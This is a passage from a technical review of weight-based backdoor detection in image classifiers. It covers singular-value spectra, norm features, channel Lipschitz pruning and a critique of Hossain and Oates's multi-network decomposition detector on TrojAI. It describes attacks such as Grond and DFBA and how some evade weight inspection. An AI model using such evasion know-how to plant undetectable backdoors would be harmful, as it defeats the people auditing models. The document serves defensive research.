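The usual solution is to write each filter as one row. The second layer of the digit classifier, a 32 × 16 × 5 × 5 tensor, becomes a matrix of 32 rows and 400 columns. The matrix describes what the layer does to one small window of its input, apart from adding the biases. Reordering the filters only reorders the rows, which leaves the singular values unchanged.

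Other layouts are possible, and Reese and colleagues point out that the singular values depend on the layout. Suppose a layer has two identical filters, each with two input channels of two cells. Both filters have the weights (1, 0) for the first channel and (0, 1) for the second. With one row per filter, the matrix has two rows, both (1, 0, 0, 1), and its singular values are 2 and 0. With a separate row for each filter and channel, the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both singular values are 1.41. The Frobenius norm is 2 with either layout. The singular values of two networks are therefore comparable only if both use the same layout.

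### What the decomposition keeps and discards

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix $W$ into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $v_i$ is an input pattern and each $u_i$ is an output pattern, all of length 1. If the layer receives $v_i$, it produces $u_i$ multiplied by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The input patterns are at right angles to each other, and so are the output patterns. By convention $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, and no input of length 1 can produce an output longer than $\sigma_1$.

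A matrix with two rows shows how this works:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first part responds to inputs whose two entries are equal, and its singular value is $\sqrt{45}$, about 6.71. The second responds to inputs whose entries are opposite, and its singular value is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. The squared singular values add up to 50, as do the squared weights. The Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{50}$, therefore gives the total strength of the parts but not how it is divided between them.

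A low-rank approximation keeps only the strongest parts of a matrix. Here, the first part alone preserves 90% of the sum of squares, and no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original. But the dropped part can matter a lot for particular inputs. The original matrix turns the input (1, −1) into (3, −1), while the approximation turns it into (0, 0). If an attacker's trigger produced that input, the approximation would hide the backdoor.

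Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row before decomposing the matrix. In the example, the average row is (3.5, 2.5), which leaves (−0.5, −2.5) and (0.5, 2.5). This removes what the rows have in common, and PCA then keeps only the directions in which they differ most. Each row can be one filter of a layer or, in methods that decompose many networks together, all the weights of one network.

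### Why a backdoor might stand out

A patch that covers a few pixels can change the class of almost any picture, so somewhere in the network a small change must cause a large response. If the trigger shifts a layer's input by $d$, it shifts the output by $Wd$, whose length is at most $\sigma_1$ times the length of $d$. It is tempting to conclude that a backdoor adds a strong low-rank part to the weights, turning a clean matrix $W_0$ into

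$$W = W_0 + \theta\, u v^\top ,$$

where $v$ is the pattern that the trigger produces in the layer's input, $u$ describes which channels respond, and $\theta$ is the strength. A detector could then look for one singular value that is too large.

An idealised illustration shows when this would work. Replace the clean weights with pure noise, an $n \times n$ matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. When $n$ is large, the singular values of this matrix fill the range from 0 to about 2. Adding a rank-one part with $\theta$ of 1 or less leaves the largest singular value near 2, so the addition is invisible in the list. If $\theta$ exceeds 1, one singular value separates from the others and appears near $\theta + 1/\theta$:

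| Strength $\theta$ of the added part | Largest singular value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 |
| 2.0 | 2.50 |
| 3.0 | 3.33 |

If $n = 1{,}000$, $\theta = 3$, and the added part is spread evenly over the matrix, each weight changes by only 0.003. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.032, so no single weight looks unusual. The Frobenius norm rises from 31.6 to 31.8, less than half a percent, which ordinary differences between training runs would easily hide. But the largest singular value is 3.33, far above the edge of the noise at 2, so a detector that used only singular values would find the addition immediately.

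### Trained weights have strong parts of their own

The weights of real clean networks contain some structure as well as noise. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) compared the singular values of trained networks with the predictions for random matrices. Most of the values followed the predictions. Only the singular vectors belonging to the largest values deviated, which suggests that these vectors hold what the network has learned.

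So a clean network already has singular values above the edge of the noise. Suppose the learned parts of a clean layer have strengths of 6, 5, 4.2, 3.5 and 3.1, and a backdoor adds one with a strength of 3. The largest singular value hardly changes, and a sixth appears above the noise, close to the fifth. A buyer could see the difference by comparing the layer with the clean version, but without that version they cannot tell which of the six parts, if any, came from an attacker.

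Researchers have not agreed on a formula for the singular values of a clean trained layer. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) cites studies in which the large values follow a power law, meaning that their frequency falls as a fixed power of their size, but Thamm and colleagues found that this does not hold in general. Without a formula to check layers against, a detector has to learn what clean layers look like from a reference collection.

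The backdoor may also have no strong component of its own. If each of five layers amplifies the trigger's effect by an extra factor of 1.5, the combined extra amplification is $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, although no single layer has changed dramatically. Reese and colleagues cite this kind of accumulation as a reason backdoors are harder to see in large networks.

Norms are also partly arbitrary. In a plain ReLU network, one can double a filter's weights and bias and halve the weights applied to its channel in the next layer. This changes the norms of both layers, but the network still computes the same function.

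### A direct test of norms

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster and colleagues tested the simplest form of the idea, that backdoored networks have larger wefights on average because backdoors require stronger layers. They computed the average Frobenius norm of the weight tensors in each ResNet from Round 11 of TrojAI, the image-classification round of September 2022. If the idea were right, the backdoored networks should have had higher averages, but their distribution overlapped heavily with that of the clean networks. At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, the accuracy was 0.5, no better than chance.

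They then gave a random forest the norm of each tensor as a separate input. A random forest is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the norm of the third tensor exceeds some value. Trained on labelled networks with the standard settings of a common software library, the forest classified held-out networks with an accuracy of 0.64.

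The norms therefore hold some information about the backdoor in how they vary across the layers. For example, if clean networks had norms of 10 and 10 in two layers and backdoored ones had 11 and 9, the average would be 10 for both groups, but either layer alone would separate them. A random forest can also use combinations of layers, such as a high norm in one layer that suggests a backdoor only if another layer has a low one. Huster and colleagues did not determine which pattern their forest used, and they write that they have no strong justification for why these features should work.

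An accuracy of 0.64 is too low for a buyer to act on, since the forest is wrong about more than one network in three. The figure is also uncertain, because the round published 288 networks in three architectures. The experiment therefore probably used about 100 ResNets, and an accuracy measured on so few could easily be off by five percentage points. The test also doesn't show how much information the weights themselves contain. A linear classifier that the same team trained on individual weights did far better on this round. When the team used singular vectors (the patterns $u_i$ and $v_i$) to describe layers without depending on the order of the units, they saw no reliable gain over sorting each layer's weights.

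### Features from the whole spectrum

A layer's singular values together form its spectrum. Two layers can have the same Frobenius norm and very different spectra, so several teams in the TrojAI programme used the whole list. Reese and colleagues describe the empirical spectral density, which is essentially a histogram of the singular values. (They often call singular values eigenvalues. The squares of the singular values of $W$ are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$.)

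Other features reduce the list to a single number. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by $\sigma_1^2$, and it is close to 1 when one part dominates. For the small matrix above, it is 50/45, or 1.11. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, here 3. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the strength is spread. It first divides each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and then computes

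$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

The shares in the example are 0.75 and 0.25, which give an entropy of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for two equal singular values. If a backdoor added one dominant part to a layer, the layer's stable rank and entropy should fall.

One team combined such features with simpler statistics of the weights, including the extremes, median, skewness and several norms. It computed some of them for whole layers and some for single channels, and passed them all to a random forest or a similar classifier. Reese and colleagues tabulate the team's results for seven rounds, none of which dealt with image classifiers. The closest was a round on object detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture. In that round, the AUC was 0.75 and the method took over 34 hours to run, partly because of the many decompositions. The team used all the features together, so we can't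 tell from these results what the singular values contributed.

For image classifiers, another team made a 100-bin histogram of each layer's weights and another of its singular values, then trained a neural network to detect backdoors from all the histograms together. On the September 2022 round, this detector had an AUC of 0.68, so it ranked a clean network as more suspicious than a backdoored one in about one in three such pairs. Its cross-entropy was 0.75, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every network a probability of one half.

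Reese and colleagues made the detector ignore the order of the layers, hoping that it would work on unfamiliar architectures, but this meant it had no information about which layer a histogram came from. They mention this and the coarseness of the histograms as possible causes of the weak results. The random forest's success with separate norms for each tensor makes the first explanation plausible, because its advantage over the average norm depended on treating the layers separately.

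The same team also made histograms of gradients computed on images carrying triggers. These gradients measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Using these histograms raised the AUC on the same round to 0.90, but the method is input-based because it needs those images.

The chapter on weight analysis also recommends features from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

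$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\, \partial w_j} .$$

The eigenvalues of the Hessian measure how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in different directions. If the loss near its minimum is $5a^2 + 0.1b^2$ for two weights $a$ and $b$, the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.2. Moving $a$ by 1 from the minimum raises the loss by 5, while moving $b$ by 1 raises it by only 0.1. These eigenvalues could help detect a backdoor if it alters this curvature. Reese and colleagues write that Hessian features have helped to solve detection competitions, but they don't report a separate score for these features.

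The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has $10^{14}$ entries, so in practice one can only estimate some of its properties. The loss also depends on labelled images, so a buyer who has only the file cannot compute the loss or its Hessian. A detector based on the Hessian is therefore input-based too, even though Reese and colleagues discuss it under weight analysis.

A small experiment in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) suggests a further problem. The researchers used trusted clean images to compute the full Hessian of a convolutional network with about 12,500 weights, trained on shrunken MNIST digits. They found that most of the weight change that implemented a backdoor lay in flat directions, where the loss on clean images barely curves. This makes sense, because a successful backdoor must leave behaviour on clean images almost unchanged. The largest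 eigenvalues on clean images describe the most sharply curved directions, so they may be a poor place to look for a backdoor. The researchers caution that larger networks may behave differently.

Several other papers on backdoors use the word "spectral" for methods that do not examine the weights of convolutional layers:

- *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) looks for poisoned training images by analysing how their feature vectors vary together.
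- Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, run clean images through a network before and after an update and compare histograms of the values inside it.
- *Z-PEFT* (2026) does use singular values of weights, including their entropy, but for small add-on modules in transformers.

The good results of such methods are therefore not evidence about the spectra of convolutional weights.

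### Ranking channels by how much they can amplify

A backdoor that depends on a few channels may have little effect on the statistics of a whole layer. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, therefore examined channels one at a time. They asked how strongly each channel can respond to a change in the picture. If $F_k(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ for picture $x$, its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L_k$ for which

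$$\lVert F_k(x) - F_k(x') \rVert \le L_k \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

holds for every pair of pictures. A channel that responds strongly to a small trigger must have a large $L_k$.

The exact constant is hard to compute, but the weights provide an upper bound. For a channel in layer $l$ whose filter has the weights $w_k$, the bound is

$$L_k \le \lVert w_k \rVert \; \sigma_1(W^{(1)})\, \sigma_1(W^{(2)}) \cdots \sigma_1(W^{(l-1)}) ,$$

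where $\sigma_1(W^{(i)})$ is the largest singular value of layer $i$. The ReLU steps drop out because they never enlarge a difference. If the two earlier layers have largest singular values of 2 and 3, and the filter has a norm of 1.5, the channel can amplify a change by at most 9. The real figure may be much lower, because the output that the first layer amplifies most need not be the input that the second layer amplifies most.

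All channels in a layer share the factors from the earlier layers, so ranking the channels requires only the weights of their own filters. Zheng and colleagues reshape each filter into a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per cell, and take its largest singular value. In the second layer of the digit classifier, this matrix would be 16 × 25. The exact calculation would need the far larger matrix that describes the filter sliding over the whole input. They also include batch normalisation, a step after many convolutions, because it rescales each channel's response.

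Their method then sets to zero the weights of every channel whose value exceeds the layer's mean by more than $u$ standard deviations. They used $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10 and $u = 5$ on TinyImageNet. If a layer's values had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, $u = 3$ would remove every channel with a value above 1.3.

To check that the ranking finds the right channels, Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor and measured how much the trigger changed each channel. This requires the trigger, so a buyer could not do it. The measured changes correlated strongly with the bounds, and most of the channels that responded exceptionally to the trigger also had exceptionally high bounds. The researchers then applied the method to ResNet18 networks backdoored with seven attacks on each dataset, with these average results:

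| Dataset | Attack success rate before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.72% | 2.81% | 94.03% | 93.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 97.47% | 1.89% | 63.43% | 62.39% |

The method needed no images and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. It also cut the success rate of an all-to-all attack from 93.89% to 1.06%. Its weakest result on CIFAR-10 was against an attack that generates a different trigger for each picture, which still succeeded 9.88% of the time.

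These are strong results for repairing a network, but every network in these experiments was known to have a backdoor, so the results don't show whether a clean network would look different. Some channels in a clean network will also lie far above their layer's mean. If the values followed a normal distribution, about one channel in 740 would exceed the mean by more than three standard deviations, so a clean network with 4,800 channels would have six or seven of them. Finding such channels therefore doesn't prove an attack. A buyer who doesn't need to know whether the network has a backdoor could still remove them as a precaution, with a small loss of accuracy.

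The best threshold also varied between architectures. For VGG-16 it was about 9 standard deviations. That threshold failed on the other networks, but values between 3 and 4 standard deviations worked reasonably well on all of them.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison with clean networks. They computed the largest channel bound in each network, for ten attacks on four datasets. Some of their ResNet18 figures are below. Imagenette is a ten-class set of larger photographs. BppAttack uses slightly coarser colours as its trigger, DFBA writes a backdoor directly into one channel per layer, and Grond is a clean-label attack designed to leave little trace in the weights.

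| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.09 | 4.92 | 4.19 | 5.31 |
| BadNets | 6.59 | 4.64 | 4.52 | 6.22 |
| Blended | 6.49 | 4.73 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| BppAttack | 9.42 | 8.76 | 7.90 | 8.82 |
| Grond | 3.60 | 3.78 | 4.33 | 3.14 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 17.7 | 21.17 | 18.7 |

DFBA is clearly distinguishable from the clean networks, and BppAttack also stands out at this poisoning rate. For BadNets and the blended attack, the figures are close to the clean ones and sometimes below them. Tajalli and colleagues tested most attacks at two poisoning rates, which gives 76 results for backdoored networks. In 56 of them, the bound is higher than the clean figure for the same dataset, so there may be a weak tendency in the expected direction. But the study gives only one clean figure per dataset, so we cannot tell whether a rise from 6.09 to 6.59 exceeds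 the normal variation between clean networks.

A threshold set for one architecture may miss most backdoored networks of another. The clean VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 had a bound of 7.75. A threshold just high enough to avoid flagging it would have flagged only five of the 19 backdoored ResNet18 networks on the same dataset.

Tajalli and colleagues also stress that a channel with a high bound may be unrelated to the trigger. To find the channels that are related, they multiply each bound by a measure of how strongly the channel responds to the trigger, compared with the same channel in a clean network. A buyer can't compute this measure because they have neither the trigger nor the clean network.

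The Grond attack takes this kind of inspection into account. On CIFAR-10 its success rate was 92.9%, yet the backdoored network's largest channel bound was 3.60, compared with 6.09 for the clean network. A detector that looked for unusually large channel bounds would have rated the backdoored network as safer than the clean one.

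## Can decomposing many networks' weights together separate clean from backdoored ones?

Clean networks vary so much that a statistic of one network, such as its largest channel bound, is hard to interpret on its own. A trace of a backdoor that is too weak to notice in one network might still show up if it recurs in hundreds. Brain researchers look for activity shared by many scans using methods that decompose all the scans at once. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, applied one of these methods to the weights of trained networks and gave the result to a random forest. Hossain and Oates (2024), in *Advancing Security in AI Systems*, added two more decompositions and tested the method on TrojAI classifiers. They report AUCs of up to 0.98, far above what norms and histograms achieved on image classifiers. The method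 needs several hundred labelled networks but no images.

### Giving every layer the same length

The decompositions work on one matrix per network, and layers hold very different numbers of weights. The MNIST networks in the 2022 study have nearly the same layout as the digit classifier described earlier, whose layers range from 400 weights to 262,144. Hossain and Oates turn each layer into 2,000 numbers by random projection. If $v$ is the list of a layer's $d$ weights, a standard version computes

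$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2000}}\, G v ,$$

where $G$ is a 2,000 × $d$ matrix of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of $r$ is a sum of all the weights in the layer, with random multipliers.

If a layer has the three weights (3, −1, 2) and the multipliers are random signs, the patterns (+, +, +), (+, +, −), (+, −, +) and (−, +, +) give the sums 4, 0, 6 and −2. The average of their squares is 14, which is also the sum of the squared weights, or the layer's squared length. With randomly drawn signs the match is only approximate, but with 2,000 sums the error in the squared length is typically about 3%. The projection also roughly preserves the distance between two networks' layers if both are multiplied by the same matrix $G$.

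The projection enlarges the digit classifier's smallest layer and shrinks the largest by a factor of 131. The largest layer's individual weights cannot be recovered from the result.

Stacking the projected layers gives each network a matrix of $L$ rows and 2,000 columns, where $L$ is the number of layers used. Hossain and Oates then apply PCA to each network separately and keep enough combinations of layers to preserve 90% of the variance. The shapes at each stage are as follows:

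| Stage | One MNIST network | One TrojAI network |
|---|---|---|
| Projected layers, stacked | 6 × 2,000 | 30 × 2,000 |
| After PCA | 4 × 2,000 | 21 × 2,000 |
| Output of independent vector analysis | 4 × 2,000 | 21 × 2,000 |
| Output of multiset canonical correlation analysis | 4 × 2,000 | 21 × 2,000 |
| Output of PARAFAC2 (which skips PCA) | 4 × 2,000 | 4 × 2,000 |
| All outputs stacked | 12 × 2,000 | 46 × 2,000 |

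For TrojAI, the method uses only the last 30 layers, which are roughly the last quarter of a DenseNet121, so it would miss a trigger-specific filter near the input.

PCA does not compress these matrices much. The TrojAI networks needed 21 components to keep 90% of the variance, while 30 equally strong, unrelated rows would need 27. The projection may be partly responsible. If each layer gets its own random matrix, any two projected rows have a correlation near zero, typically about 0.02 in size, regardless of the weights. PCA then does little more than keep the layers with the largest norms.

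The six rows for MNIST are hard to explain, because two of the six layers that the 2022 study lists for this network are pooling layers, which have no weights. Yet Hossain and Oates write that $L = 6$ covers the weights of all the layers. If the rows for the pooling layers were zeros, the matrix would have at most four components with any variance.

### Independent vector analysis

Independent vector analysis (IVA) extends independent component analysis (ICA), which works on a single dataset. ICA treats the rows of a matrix $X$ as mixtures of hidden signals called sources, and looks for a mixing matrix $A$ and sources $S$ with

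$$X = A S$$

such that the rows of $S$ are statistically independent. PCA only makes its components uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. As Arvila, Nordhausen and colleagues (2025), in *Independent vector analysis*, explain, ICA can recover the sources only up to their order and sign, and only if at most one of them has a normal distribution.

IVA does this for $K$ datasets at once, here one for each network:

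$$X^{[k]} = A^{[k]} S^{[k]}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K .$$

Each network has its own mixing matrix and its own sources. The sources within a network are independent of one another, but each should be related to the source with the same index in every other network.

Arvila and colleagues illustrate this with five colour pictures. They split each picture into its red, green and blue versions, which gave three datasets of five pictures each, and scrambled each dataset with a different random mixing matrix. IVA can use the resemblance between the three versions of a picture to separate the pictures and to keep each picture's versions together. The recovered pictures were recognisable but far from perfect, with an error of about 0.47 on a scale from 0 (perfect separation) to 1. Arvila and colleagues attribute the error partly to their algorithm, which ignored the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

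To find the sources, IVA estimates a demixing matrix $D^{[k]}$ for each network, with $S^{[k]} = D^{[k]} X^{[k]}$, and minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(s_n^{[k]}\big) - I\big(s_n^{[1]}, \dots, s_n^{[K]}\big) \right) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \left|\det D^{[k]}\right| .$$

Here $s_n^{[k]}$ is source $n$ of network $k$, and its entropy $H$ measures how spread out and unpredictable its values are. The mutual information $I$ measures how strongly the matching sources of different networks depend on each other, and it is zero if they are independent. The last term stops the algorithm from lowering the entropy by shrinking everything towards zero.

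Only the mutual information connects the networks. Anderson, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Vector Analysis*, point out that if the sources have no dependence across datasets, IVA is the same as running ICA on each dataset separately. The order of the sources would then be arbitrary in each network, so source 3 of one network would not correspond to source 3 of another.

### Canonical correlation and PARAFAC2

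Canonical correlation analysis takes two datasets and looks for a weighted sum of the rows in each, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. The multiset version (MCCA) does this for $K$ datasets. It computes

$$s_j^{[k]} = \big(w_j^{[k]}\big)^\top X^{[k]}$$

for each network and chooses the weightings $w_j^{[k]}$ that make the $K$ results agree. It then looks for the next set of weightings at right angles to those already found. One way to measure agreement is the determinant of the correlation matrix of the $K$ results, which should be small. With two networks whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the determinant is $1 - \rho^2$, which is 1 for unrelated results and 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9.

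MCCA uses only second-order statistics, meaning variances and correlations. Suppose a source in one network takes positive and negative values equally often, and the matching source in another network is its square. The first source completely determines the second, but their correlation is zero, so MCCA would miss the link. IVA can use such a link if its model of the sources allows for it. Arvila and colleagues show that IVA essentially becomes MCCA when the sources are normally distributed and the demixing matrices are restricted to be orthogonal.

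PARAFAC2 makes no assumption of statistical independence. It approximates the stacked matrix $W^{[k]}$ of each network, without PCA, as

$$W^{[k]} \approx A \,\mathrm{diag}\big(c^{[k]}\big)\, \big(S^{[k]}\big)^\top .$$

With $M$ components, $A$ is an $L \times M$ matrix, shared by all networks, that gives each layer's contribution to each component. The $M$ numbers in $c^{[k]}$ give the strength of each component in network $k$. The columns of $S^{[k]}$ are patterns of 2,000 numbers that can differ between networks, but $(S^{[k]})^\top S^{[k]}$ must be the same for every network. The patterns can therefore rotate together but must keep their lengths and the angles between them.

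Without this condition, according to *An AO-ADMM approach to constraining PARAFAC2 on all modes* (Roald, Schenker and colleagues, 2021), the model would become an ordinary factorisation of all the matrices placed side by side, which generally has many equally good solutions. With the condition, the solution is unique given enough matrices. Acar, Roald and colleagues (2022), in *Tracing Evolving Networks Using Tensor Factorizations vs. ICA-Based Approaches*, a study of brain scans that Hossain co-wrote, quote $M(M+1)(M+2)(M+3)/24$ matrices as sufficient for $M$ components. For the four components used on the classifiers, this is 35 networks, and both collections are much larger.

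PCA of one network ranks patterns by how much of its variance they explain. A backdoor that accounts for 1% of the variance would probably be discarded, and even if it were kept, nothing would distinguish it from the other weak patterns. If the same weak pattern recurred in 200 backdoored networks, IVA or MCCA could use that repetition to find it. PARAFAC2 could find a combination of layers that is stronger in the backdoored networks than in the clean ones.

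This is harder for IVA and MCCA because PCA discards a tenth of each network's variance before they compare the networks. PARAFAC2 avoids that loss, but it fits only four components, chosen to reproduce as much of the weights as possible, so it also favours strong patterns over weak ones.

### Do the columns of different networks correspond?

IVA and MCCA compare column 700 of one network's matrix with column 700 of every other, so they depend on columns corresponding across networks, as pixels do between the red and green versions of a picture.

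For weights, the correspondence requires at least that the same random matrices be applied to every network. Hossain and Oates don't say whether they did this. They could have reused the matrices for the MNIST networks, which all have the same architecture. The TrojAI networks have three architectures with different layer sizes, so one matrix can't work for all of them. A ResNet50 and a DenseNet121 would then be correlated only by chance, and IVA would have no link between them to use.

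Even with a shared matrix, two networks trained from different random starts have their hidden units in different orders. Huster and colleagues found it important to sort the weights of such networks before comparing them. Hossain and Oates consider it an advantage that their method does not use this preprocessing.

PARAFAC2 also requires layers to correspond across networks, because it gives all networks the same matrix $A$. For example, the twelfth layer from the end would have to play the same role in a ResNet50 as in an Inception-v3. In simulations on brain data, Acar and colleagues found that IVA was the most accurate method when $A$ differed between datasets.

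The projection also weakens IVA's main advantage over MCCA. Each projected number is a sum of hundreds or thousands of weights multiplied by random numbers, and such sums are close to normally distributed whatever the distribution of the weights. Normal sources have no higher-order structure within a network for IVA to use. IVA can still tell them apart if they have different patterns of correlation across networks, but a mismatch between columns would destroy those correlations.

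The number of columns is also small for so many networks. Acar and colleagues report that IVA's performance depends on sample size and suffers as the number of datasets grows. If Hossain and Oates fitted all 1,100 TrojAI networks at once, each source would have a 1,100 × 1,100 correlation matrix, estimated from 2,000 columns. If the networks had nothing in common, all the eigenvalues of the true matrix would be 1, but those of the estimated matrix would range from about 0.07 to 3.0, so IVA could find shared sources where none exist.

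None of this rules out a usable signal. In the MNIST experiment, for example, the target class is always 9. If poisoning raises the average weight in the row for 9, as Fields and colleagues argued, the same 512 last-layer weights shift upwards in every backdoored network. Because the shift affects the whole row, the order of the hidden units doesn't matter. A shared random matrix would carry the shift into the projected numbers, and a classifier could learn to recognise it, but it would then have learned to recognise networks that target 9.

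### The experiments

For the MNIST experiment, Hossain and Oates trained 450 networks, half of them backdoored. As the trigger, they added a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels to the lower right corner of the zeros, and they relabelled those images as nines. The backdoored networks had an average clean accuracy of 98.85%, compared with 99.02% for the clean ones, and an attack success rate of 99.92%. Hossain and Oates trained the detector on 400 of the networks and tested it on the other 50.

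The TrojAI experiment used the 1,000 published training networks and the 100 networks of one hidden test set from June 2020. These are ResNet50, DenseNet121 and Inception-v3 networks, and the backdoors are all-to-one.

Hossain and Oates tried three classifiers on the decomposed weights. Besides the random forest, which had 4,000 trees in the 2024 study, they used a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a network the label of the most similar training networks. The AUCs were:

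| Experiment | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IVA alone (2022) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MNIST, all three decompositions (2024) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| TrojAI, all three decompositions (2024) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The random forest's cross-entropy was 0.32, 0.22 and 0.31 in the three experiments, well below the 0.69 of an uninformative detector.

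When Hossain and Oates used each decomposition alone, PARAFAC2 gave the highest accuracy, followed by IVA and then MCCA. They attribute PARAFAC2's lead to the fact that it makes no statistical assumptions and doesn't use PCA, which loses information.

In the 2022 study, however, IVA did much worse without PCA. Hossain and Oates tested MNIST networks with two, four and six PCA components and without PCA, and four components gave the best AUC. They conclude that two components lose information and that the rest of the variance is mostly noise. This is hard to accept because the networks have six layers, so keeping six components discards nothing. IVA can undo any invertible transformation of its input, so six components and no PCA should pose the same problem. If two of the six rows were zeros, neither version would have a proper solution, because IVA needs matrices of full rank. The worse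 result without PCA might then be unrelated to noise.

### Does it work for any trigger?

Hossain and Oates claim that their method makes no assumption about the trigger. The decompositions make none, but the random forest learns from examples, and in the MNIST experiment every backdoored example has the same patch in the same corner and misclassifies the same digit as the same other digit. The 50 test networks repeat this backdoor. A detector that recognised only this attack could score 0.98, so the result can't show that the method would find a different patch or target.

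The TrojAI experiment is better evidence because the polygons vary in shape and colour. But it covers only polygon triggers that work on all classes, and the test networks were produced the same way as the training networks.

The 2024 study also trained the detector on one collection and tested it on the other:

| Training networks | Test networks | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | TrojAI | 0.66 | 0.59 |
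| TrojAI | MNIST | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Both | MNIST | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Both | TrojAI | 0.94 | 0.35 |

Detectors trained on TrojAI networks had an AUC of 0.96 on TrojAI networks but only 0.75 on MNIST networks, although Hossain and Oates write that they "excel on MNIST". Most of what the forest learns therefore seems to be specific to the collection it was trained on. Training on both collections restores the high scores, but then the forest is again tested on kinds of network it was trained on.

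It is also unclear how this experiment was possible. A random forest needs the same number of inputs in use as in training, but the MNIST networks produce 12 rows and the TrojAI networks produce 46. Hossain and Oates do not explain how they handled the difference.

### The comparison with other detectors

Hossain and Oates ran several input-based detectors on the same test networks. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm reconstruct triggers, ABS stimulates individual units inside the network, and Universal Litmus Patterns feeds the network a few specially optimised images. The table gives the 2024 figures, with IVA alone added from the 2022 study. Times are in seconds:

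| Detector | MNIST AUC | MNIST time | TrojAI AUC | TrojAI time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.78 | 1,346 | 0.76 | 5,234 |
| ABS | 0.82 | 1,565 | 0.77 | 6,209 |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | 0.85 | 2,514 | 0.79 | 8,751 |
| K-Arm | 0.91 | 541 | 0.87 | 1,342 |
| Weights, IVA alone | 0.91 | 145 | not tested | not tested |
| Weights, all three decompositions | 0.98 | 167 | 0.96 | 809 |

Three other detectors in the 2024 comparison had AUCs of at most 0.79. IVA appeared to beat every rival clearly in the 2022 comparison, but that comparison didn't include K-Arm, whose score of 0.91 would have equalled IVA's.

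The MNIST comparison gives the weight-based method an advantage. Its random forest was trained on about 200 networks with exactly the backdoor it had to detect, while a trigger-reconstruction method examines each network without such examples. The backdoor also affects images from only one class, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for a change that sends images of all classes to the target. Universal Litmus Patterns also learns from labelled networks, so its AUC of 0.85 is the fairer comparison in that respect.

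On MNIST, the weight-based method was about eight times as fast as Neural Cleanse and three times as fast as K-Arm. On TrojAI, it was only 1.7 times as fast as K-Arm. A buyer would also have to obtain or train the reference collection of 400 or 1,000 networks, which would take far longer than any of the times in the table.

Both studies give 95% confidence intervals, computed as

$$\pm\, 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} ,$$

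where $a$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of networks classified. With 50 MNIST and 100 TrojAI test networks, the formula often gives different values from those in the 2024 study:

| Detector | MNIST accuracy | Printed | Recomputed | TrojAI accuracy | Printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.77 | ±0.13 | ±0.12 | 0.76 | ±0.10 | ±0.08 |
| ABS | 0.81 | ±0.11 | ±0.11 | 0.77 | ±0.10 | ±0.08 |
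| Universal Litmus Patterns | 0.84 | ±0.10 | ±0.10 | 0.78 | ±0.10 | ±0.08 |
| K-Arm | 0.91 | ±0.09 | ±0.08 | 0.86 | ±0.12 | ±0.07 |
| Weights, all three decompositions | 0.97 | ±0.06 | ±0.05 | 0.96 | ±0.07 | ±0.04 |

All the printed intervals for TrojAI are too wide, so they understate how precise the results are. In the 2022 study, the interval for the researchers' own method is too narrow. They report ±0.06 for its AUC of 0.91, but the formula gives ±0.08. That formula is for accuracies, and a standard approximation for AUCs gives about ±0.09, assuming 25 clean and 25 backdoored test networks.

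Hossain and Oates take the narrow intervals as a sign that their method is more robust than the others. But the formula produces a narrower interval for any accuracy closer to 1, so the width gives no information beyond the accuracy. The formula also works badly near 1. Wilson's formula, which works better there, gives a range from 0.87 to 0.99 for 48 correct answers out of 50.

An accuracy of 0.97 is odd for 50 networks, because 48 correct classifications give 0.96 and 49 give 0.98. The figure may be an average over several runs, though the study doesn't mention any.

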